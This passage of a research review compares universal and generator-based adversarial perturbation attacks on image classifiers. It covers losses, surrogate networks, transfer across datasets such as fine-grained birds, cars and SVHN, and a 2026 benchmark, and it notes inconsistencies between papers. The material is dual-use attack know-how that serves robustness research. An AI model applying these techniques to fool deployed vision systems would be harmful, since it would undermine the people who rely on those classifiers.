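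*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares universal perturbations trained with many different losses under common settings, some by optimising the pattern directly and some through a generator. Under any given loss, ImageNet and MS-COCO gave similar results, as expected if the perturbation is dominant. There was also no significant difference between direct optimisation and a generator, which supports the idea that generators transfer better than per-image attacks because they have to fit many images at once.

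UAP is a clear exception. Mopuri and Garg ran it on scene photographs from Places-205 to attack ImageNet classifiers. Its fooling rate was 73.09% on CaffeNet and 28.17% on GoogLeNet, compared with about 93% and 79% when it used ImageNet photographs. Mopuri and colleagues later ran it on Gaussian noise, and the resulting perturbation fooled GoogLeNet 10.56% of the time, compared with 10.29% for untrained random noise.

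The boundary explanation fits these failures well, since UAP crosses boundaries near its training images, and scenes or noise may lie near the wrong ones. But the algorithm may also cause the failures. Each step is just long enough to cross the nearest boundary, and the process stops once it has fooled enough training images. If the surrogate has low confidence on unfamiliar images, small steps will change their labels and the algorithm will stop with a weak pattern. Zhang and colleagues' procedure rescales the pattern to the full budget at every step and runs for 1,000 steps, however easily the images are fooled. Running UAP on Places-205 with that schedule would show whether the boundaries or the algorithm caused the failures.

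Even losses that tolerate substitute training images have limits. MS-COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365 all contain ordinary photographs, so they test only a small domain shift. When Zhang and colleagues trained on white images or Gaussian noise, the attack was weaker. The background images apparently need some of the structure of real images, though they may not need meaningful content. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), later work replaced the substitute photographs with artificial jigsaw patterns. Lee and colleagues found that rotating and rescaling plain noise weakened attacks, while doing the same to crops of the perturbation strengthened them.

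Chest X-rays are a harder test of the same prediction. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, X-rays were the weakest source images in eight of nine comparisons across three targets and three budgets, even though the surrogate was trained on X-rays. The loss and surrogate were the same, so the source images do matter here. X-rays are grey and look much alike, which might make them a poor background for learning a pattern that works on colour photographs. They also resemble the target's images least, which is the reason the manifold explanation would give.

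The dominant-perturbation account may not apply to generators, because they receive each image as input and Zhang and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations don't dominate. However, targeted TTP generators trained on paintings did about as well as those trained on photographs. Measuring the logit correlations for a trained generator's output would show which kind of perturbation it resembles, but none of these papers reports doing so.

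### What carries over to another network

If a perturbation works by adding features that many classifiers share, a pattern that one network classifies as a sea lion should also be classified as a sea lion by others. Zhang and colleagues' patterns mostly were not. A pattern trained on VGG-16 made that network predict "sea lion" for 82.90% of images, but VGG-19 did so for only 13.69%. A pattern trained on VGG-19 produced a rate of 44.53% on VGG-16. Between any other pair of their five networks, the rate was at most 1.63%, yet the same patterns still caused errors on 35% to 60% of images.

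This fits the boundary explanation better, since networks that share a boundary can still have different classes beyond it. But it doesn't rule out shared features. TTP's targeted perturbations transferred between different architectures at rates well above 50% in some cases, using a larger budget and a different perturbation for each image. A fixed pattern may rely on features specific to one network even though features that transfer better exist.

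The strongest evidence for shared features comes from changing the surrogate's training data. Generators trained on the same paintings with the same loss transferred far less to ImageNet networks when the surrogate was trained on X-rays. But a network trained on X-rays would also have different boundaries, so the result fits both explanations.

Some of the evidence is only correlational. Mopuri and colleagues compared four perturbations of VGG-16 and found that the more a perturbation shifted the input to the last layer, the more often it fooled the network:

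| Perturbation | Relative shift | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, no images | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, Gaussian noise | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, real photographs | 3.169 | 77.77% |

They say that this explains why the loss works, but four points from one network can't establish that, and the perturbations differ in more than the size of the shift. They also found that, over the course of training, the response to the pattern alone rises along with the change the pattern causes in a real image's features. Both quantities would tend to grow during training anyway. Zhang and colleagues' correlations have a similar limit. Patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 produce more similar logits than patterns for other pairs of networks and also transfer better, but the two architectures are nearly identical, which could explain both the similar logits and the better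 transfer.

*Fast Feature Fool* includes a rare test in which the target's classes change too. Mopuri and Garg made patterns using networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on networks of the same or nearly the same architecture trained on Places-205, which has 205 kinds of scene. On VGG-16, the fooling rate changed by 3.96 points for their pattern and 18.89 points for UAP. They conclude that a pattern made without data is less tied to one dataset. But UAP may still be the stronger attack on Places-205. If it started from the 77.8% that Mopuri and colleagues list for it, it still fooled about 59% of the scene photographs. *Fast Feature Fool* started from 47.10%, so it fooled at most about 51%.

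## What the cases have in common and where their results conflict

The table below lists the main losses, where each one operates in the surrogate, what information it needs, and the strictest kind of shift it was tested on.

| Loss | Computed on | Labels or target data needed | Source data | Strictest shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (GAP) | Class scores | Labels or the surrogate's predictions | ImageNet | None, only new architectures |
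| Relativistic cross-entropy | Change in class scores | Labels or the surrogate's predictions | ImageNet, paintings, comics, X-rays | Full (X-ray surrogate) |
| Feature distance | One middle layer | None | ImageNet, paintings, comics, X-rays | Full (X-ray surrogate) |
| Cosine feature loss | One middle layer | None | ImageNet, and birds in one test | Full |
| Single-channel distance (NAT) | One channel of a middle layer | None, but a second network ranks the channels | ImageNet | Full |
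| Band-split loss (FACL-Attack) | Two middle layers | None | ImageNet | Full |
| CLIP vectors as fixed targets (GAMA) | One surrogate layer | A record of which classes occur together | Pascal VOC, MS-COCO | Full |
| CLIP as a second surrogate (PDCL-Attack) | One middle layer and CLIP's output | The class of every image | ImageNet | Full |
| Two-way KL divergence (TTP) | Class scores or final features | About 1,300 photographs per target class | ImageNet, paintings | Image-only |
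| Example matching (CD-MTA) | One middle layer and the generator's encoder | One example image at attack time | 200 ImageNet classes | Full |
| Activation maximisation | All convolutional layers | None | None, or noise | Full, in one test |

Losses on class scores need labels or predictions, while most losses on intermediate features need neither. Papers report far more results under full domain shift for the feature losses, so comparing the two groups depends on later papers that reran the older methods.

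### Relativistic loss against cross-entropy

In later tests on ImageNet networks, the relativistic loss mostly did better. Nakka and Alahi attacked 41 networks with generators trained against VGG-16. The relativistic generator had a higher fooling rate than GAP on 33 of them and averaged 41.9%, compared with 37.8% for GAP. It had the higher rate on all 18 hybrid or efficiency-oriented designs, but on only 9 of the 16 convolutional networks. On DenseNet-121, GAP reached 80.9% and the relativistic generator 62.7%. In the 2019 experiments, which used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the relativistic loss was almost nine points ahead on DenseNet-121.

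In the same paper, the relativistic attack's lead disappears under full domain shift. Average accuracy on the nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft was 69.8% after GAP and 70.7% after the relativistic attack. GAP was stronger on five classifiers and weaker on four, sometimes by a large margin. It was 10.5 points stronger on one aircraft classifier and 7.4 points weaker on one car classifier. GAP was stronger on all three ResNet-50 targets, and the relativistic loss was stronger on all three SENet-154 targets.

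But the comparison depends on whose version of GAP is used. Yang, Jeong and Yoon reported 79.30% accuracy under GAP on the same nine classifiers, also with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The individual results for the relativistic loss in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* average 69.94%. On these figures, the relativistic loss leads GAP by 9.4 points instead of trailing it by 0.9.

The relativistic result is more stable than the GAP result. Zhang and colleagues trained their own relativistic generator for one pass through ImageNet, while Nakka and Alahi used the one its original authors released, and the averages differ by less than a point. Nakka and Alahi retrained GAP themselves and changed how the generators they trained pad the edges of an image, so the loss is not the only difference in their test. With an X-ray surrogate, Nakka and Salzmann found GAP about 7 points ahead of the relativistic loss.

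#### The targeted re-tests

In their 2021 work on targeted attacks, Naseer and colleagues compared the two older methods on ImageNet networks at a budget of 16. These are success rates in percent, averaged over ten target classes:

| Surrogate → target | GAP | Relativistic method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 16.19 | 16.26 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 5.89 | 5.73 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 47.85 | 54.28 |
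| DenseNet-121 → Wide ResNet-50 | 34.79 | 46.01 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 71.72 | 73.57 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 58.47 | 64.58 |

The methods are practically tied on all four targets when VGG-19 is the surrogate, but the relativistic method leads by an average of 6.6 points with DenseNet-121 and 5.2 points with ResNet-50. In the test with 100 target classes, its lead on ordinary networks ranges from 1.6 to 5.5 points.

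The printed formula for the targeted relativistic loss gives the generator the same gradient as ordinary cross-entropy towards the target class, so the relativistic loss may not explain these gains. If the code followed the formula, the two methods' central losses are equivalent, and the 11-point gap must come from other differences, such as GAP's logarithm, the way each method enforces the budget, or the random starting weights. The code may instead have used a different targeted loss, but in that case the paper doesn't describe what was tested.

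### Feature losses against class-score losses

The evidence for feature losses is much stronger under full domain shift. Zhang and colleagues trained relativistic and cosine-loss generators themselves, with the same generator architecture, source images, optimiser settings and training length. The table shows average percentage accuracy after attack at a perturbation budget of 10. The simpler datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN.

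| Surrogate | Fine-grained, relativistic | Fine-grained, cosine | Simpler datasets, relativistic | Simpler datasets, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.94 | 51.07 | 65.97 | 59.94 |
| VGG-19 | 63.64 | 58.71 | 74.30 | 59.93 |
| ResNet-152 | 57.36 | 47.08 | 65.92 | 64.59 |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.91 | 29.23 | 65.14 | 66.73 |

On birds, cars and aircraft, the cosine loss is 5 to 33 points stronger with every surrogate. On the simpler datasets, it is barely ahead with ResNet-152 and behind with DenseNet-169.

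The DenseNet-169 generators give the clearest evidence that the choice of loss matters more when the target's dataset changes. On six other ImageNet networks, the two losses were almost equally effective, with average accuracy falling to 14.4% under the relativistic loss and 13.0% under the cosine loss. On the fine-grained classifiers, the same generators left accuracy at 61.9% with the relativistic loss and 29.2% with the cosine loss, a difference that testing only on ImageNet would have almost entirely missed.

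The cosine loss has one advantage in this comparison because its layer can be tuned. Zhang and colleagues tried several layers of each surrogate and measured the attacks on the test datasets. With ResNet-152, an early layer worked best for the simpler datasets, a middle layer for the fine-grained ones and a late layer for ImageNet. They conclude that early features are more similar across domains and later features are more specific to a single domain.

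This partly contradicts Nakka and Salzmann, who found that the same middle layer nearly always transferred best and that late layers did worse, including on ImageNet networks. They used a distance loss instead of cosine similarity, which might explain the disagreement. Running both losses at every layer of the same surrogate would show whether it does. Until then, an attacker who can't test on the target has no reliable way to choose between an early and a middle layer.

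The ranking among newer feature losses is also less certain than it appears. Nakka and Alahi write that NAT beats FACL-Attack by 3.5 points on the fine-grained classifiers, but their table gives 40.94% and 44.05%, a difference of 3.1. Yang and colleagues originally reported the same FACL-Attack figure, and found a standard deviation of 1.25 points across three training runs of the complete method. NAT probably has a small lead over that version.

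With a single query, though, NAT does not beat the strongest older result. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* has an optional attention module that gives more weight to positions where the surrogate's channels respond strongly on average. With this module and VGG-16, the attack cut accuracy to 40.65%, slightly below NAT's single-query result. Nakka and Alahi compare NAT only with the basic version, which cut accuracy to 50.9%.

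### How much changes when the loss stays the same

Several choices unrelated to the form of the loss can change the result as much as replacing the loss. The rows below show average accuracy on the nine fine-grained classifiers, except the row on random starting weights, which covers a single aircraft classifier.

| What changes | Accuracy after attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, VGG-19 to DenseNet-169 (cosine loss) | 58.71 → 29.23 | 29.5 |
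| Queries per image, 1 to 10 (NAT) | 40.94 → 17.97 | 23.0 |
| Blur added to the output (relativistic, ResNet-152) | 57.36 → 71.79 | 14.4 |
| Research group running GAP (VGG-16) | 79.30 or 69.78 | 9.5 |
| Random starting weights, five runs (cosine loss) | 57.37 to 62.02 | 4.7 |
| Crops, flips and colour changes (cosine loss, VGG-19) | 58.71 → 62.29 | 3.6 |
| **Loss, cross-entropy to relativistic** (VGG-16) | 69.78 → 70.67 | 0.9 |
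| **Loss, relativistic to cosine** (VGG-16) | 69.94 → 51.07 | 18.9 |

The choice of surrogate has the largest effect, and no surrogate is best for every target. DenseNet-169 gives the strongest cosine attack on the fine-grained classifiers but the weakest on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack is 72.0%, compared with 57.4% for VGG-16. Results for a new loss tested with only one surrogate may therefore reflect how well that surrogate suits the targets.

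The choice of surrogate still matters when several are combined. Zhang and colleagues trained one generator against VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 together, which lowered the SENet-154 bird classifier's accuracy to 29.15%, compared with 52.99% when they used VGG-16 alone. They conclude that ensembles help considerably. But DenseNet-169 alone lowered it to 29.29% and did better than the ensemble on the corresponding car and aircraft classifiers, so most of the gain over VGG-16 could come from including one good surrogate.

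#### Smoothing and image changes

With all four surrogates, smoothing weakened the relativistic attack on the fine-grained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.41% to 86.70%, undoing most of the attack's effect. In the 2019 experiments, the same kind of 3×3 blur greatly strengthened attacks on hardened ImageNet networks. These results are compatible if ordinary classifiers depend on fine detail that hardened networks have learned to ignore. For targeted attacks, Naseer and colleagues found that a blur helped TTP even against an ordinary network trained on stylised images, a kind of training that makes networks rely less on local texture.

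Results also conflict on random changes to the training images. Crops, flips and colour changes weakened the cosine attack with VGG-19, while similar changes gave TTP one of its largest gains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such changes don't alter the overall distribution of pixel values enough to simulate a new domain. That may explain why they do little to help an attack on unfamiliar datasets, but not why they make it worse. In TTP, the altered copies must also all match one target class, which favours patterns that survive the changes, whereas an untargeted cosine loss compares each image only with its own clean version.

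#### Training length and learning rate

Counting passes through the data exaggerates differences in training length. Zhang and colleagues trained for one pass through 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, while Naseer and colleagues trained TTP for 20 passes through 50,000, or 1 million images in total. Ten passes through the 80,000 paintings used in 2019 come to 800,000 images. The generators therefore process roughly similar numbers of images, but some train on the same images many more times.

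Repeated passes over the source images could encourage a generator to overfit to them, though none of these papers tests this by holding the total amount of training constant. TTP needs less training than the older methods. On the network trained on stylised images, TTP after one pass beat GAP and the relativistic method after 20 passes. TTP's learning rate was 0.0001, half that of Zhang and colleagues, and no comparison isolates the effect of that difference either.

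#### Variation between runs

Zhang and colleagues, unusually, repeated their training. Over five runs of the cosine loss, accuracy on three fine-grained SENet-154 classifiers had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.9 points. Averaging over nine classifiers doesn't remove this variation, because all nine results come from the same generator. In Yang and colleagues' three runs of the cosine loss, the nine-classifier average had a standard deviation of 1.18 points. The 0.9-point difference between GAP and the relativistic loss is therefore too small to rank them, but the cosine loss's 18.9-point lead over the relativistic loss is far too large to come from random starting weights.

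#### Image resolution

The generators train on 224×224 images but are applied to 32×32 images of house numbers and 448×448 photographs of birds. A convolutional generator accepts images of any size, but training mostly determines the scale of its pattern in pixels. A texture that repeats every 16 pixels appears 14 times across a training image, 28 times across a bird photograph and only twice across a house number. The pattern's size relative to the object therefore varies greatly, even though the perturbation budget is the same in all three cases.

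Zhang and colleagues also suggest that small images widen the gap from ImageNet by producing coarser intermediate features. They don't attack the same dataset at several resolutions, which would separate the effect of resolution from that of other differences between datasets.

### How unseen are the unseen domains?

A target classifier may have been trained on the attacker's dataset even under full domain shift, where the attacker has no access to the target's data. Researchers often start a classifier for a small dataset from ImageNet weights and then train it further. If the bird, car and aircraft classifiers were trained this way, they began with the same kind of features that the attack learned to damage.

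Zhang and colleagues built these targets with DCL, a training method for fine-grained recognition, on ResNet-50, SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101 backbones. They don't state whether the targets started from ImageNet weights, but the input normalisation suggests they may have. The fine-grained classifiers use ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, while the classifiers for simpler datasets use 0.5 for both. A network with ImageNet weights needs ImageNet's values, although people also use those values out of habit.

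The internal features look similar too. Zhang and colleagues averaged the channels of a middle layer in an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 and in a car classifier, and both maps highlighted the car in a photograph. They found this surprising because the car classifier is a "completely different target model". It would be less surprising if the car classifier had first been trained on ImageNet.

Their attack in the opposite direction fits the same explanation. Using a bird classifier as the surrogate and 5,794 bird photographs as source data, they trained a cosine-loss generator and tested it on the other datasets:

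| Target dataset | Clean accuracy | After attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 91.99 | 57.90 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet | 74.17 | 44.15 | 30.0 |
| Cars | 93.17 | 68.25 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27 | 54.57 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78 | 82.62 | 11.2 |
| STL-10 | 77.59 | 71.43 | 6.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.03 | 91.67 | 4.4 |

(The clean figures for aircraft and cars average the two backbones used in this test.)

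The three groups of networks that use ImageNet's normalisation lost the most accuracy. But they also take the largest images, so this result doesn't prove that shared weights are the cause. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on chest X-rays, shared ImageNet weights made transfer much stronger, which makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it for these networks.

Shared pretraining can't fully explain why the attacks transfer. With an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 as the surrogate, the cosine attack cut accuracy by 36 points on CIFAR-10 and 52 points on CIFAR-100, although those classifiers show no sign of ImageNet pretraining. It cut accuracy by only 8 points on STL-10, even though that dataset has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and larger images, closer to ImageNet's in size.

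#### House numbers

On SVHN, the same attack reduced accuracy from 96.03% to 90.44%. A lack of shared weights is one possible reason, but SVHN also differs from ImageNet in its pixel values, resolution and subject. A digit classifier can rely on a few high-contrast strokes, which a small texture may not hide.

Pixel values seem to explain part of the resistance. When Zhang and colleagues randomly varied the mean and spread of the training images before they reached the surrogate, the attack on SVHN became stronger for every surrogate. In the best result, with DenseNet-169, accuracy fell from 86.12% to 81.54%, so most predictions were still correct.

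Perturbations can still manipulate an SVHN classifier, however. CD-MTA made one output the chosen digit 19.26% of the time, well above the rate possible without control over the output. It used a larger perturbation budget than the cosine attack (16 instead of 10), and its generator received an example of the desired digit, which gave it information about the target domain that the cosine attack lacked.

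A direct test of shared pretraining would train two classifiers on birds and two on house numbers, starting one of each pair from random weights and the other from ImageNet weights. If the ImageNet-initialized classifiers were much easier to attack on both datasets, the fine-grained results would be weaker evidence of transfer to truly unseen domains than has been claimed.

### The 2026 benchmark

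Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16. They tested the attacks on four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. All 13 targets classify ImageNet images, so the benchmark doesn't test full domain shift.

Seven of the attacks are generation-based. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for the two with the highest overall averages and for dSVA.

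| Targets | Relativistic loss | Feature distance | dSVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional networks | 97.7 | 99.2 | 84.5 |
| 4 vision transformers | 60.8 | 78.9 | 53.0 |
| 5 defences | 54.3 | 52.7 | 42.1 |
| All 13 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 58.5 |

The feature distance loss leads overall because of its results on transformers. Both older methods score close to 100% on ordinary convolutional networks, which makes the losses hard to compare there. The relativistic loss is slightly ahead against the defences.

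The success rates include images that a target misclassified before the attack. Neither generator achieved much against the adversarially trained network, where the relativistic generator scored 42.1% and the feature-distance generator 41.1%, while even a basic per-image attack scored 39.7%.

The transformer results conflict with those of Nakka and Alahi, who found average fooling rates of 17.9% for the relativistic loss and 15.5% for feature distance on seven transformers. On Swin, which both papers tested, they measured 18.9% and 17.9%, compared with 68.7% and 94.1% in the benchmark. The benchmark's larger perturbation budget and different success measure account for some of the gap. A different surrogate could account for much of the rest, since Nakka and Alahi used VGG-16 for both losses.

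Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 as their default surrogate but don't list the surrogate used for each generator. The default can't apply to all seven, because dSVA relies on DINO and MAE. The benchmark uses the same photographs, targets and budget throughout, but doesn't establish that the generators were trained against the same surrogate. It also leaves out GAP, *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, FACL-Attack and NAT, so its results can't show whether the relativistic loss beats cross-entropy or which of the newer feature losses is best.

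Generators outperform some attacks that optimise each image separately, but not the strongest ones. Nakka and Salzmann's generator beat a ten-step attack with the same loss by 45 points. In the benchmark, a basic ten-step attack averages 27.7%, far below the best generator's 75.1%, but five newer per-image attacks score higher than that generator. The strongest, OPS, reaches 91.2% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate by combining gradients from many altered images and randomly perturbed versions of the surrogate. This takes repeated computation for every image, whereas a trained generator needs only one forward pass.
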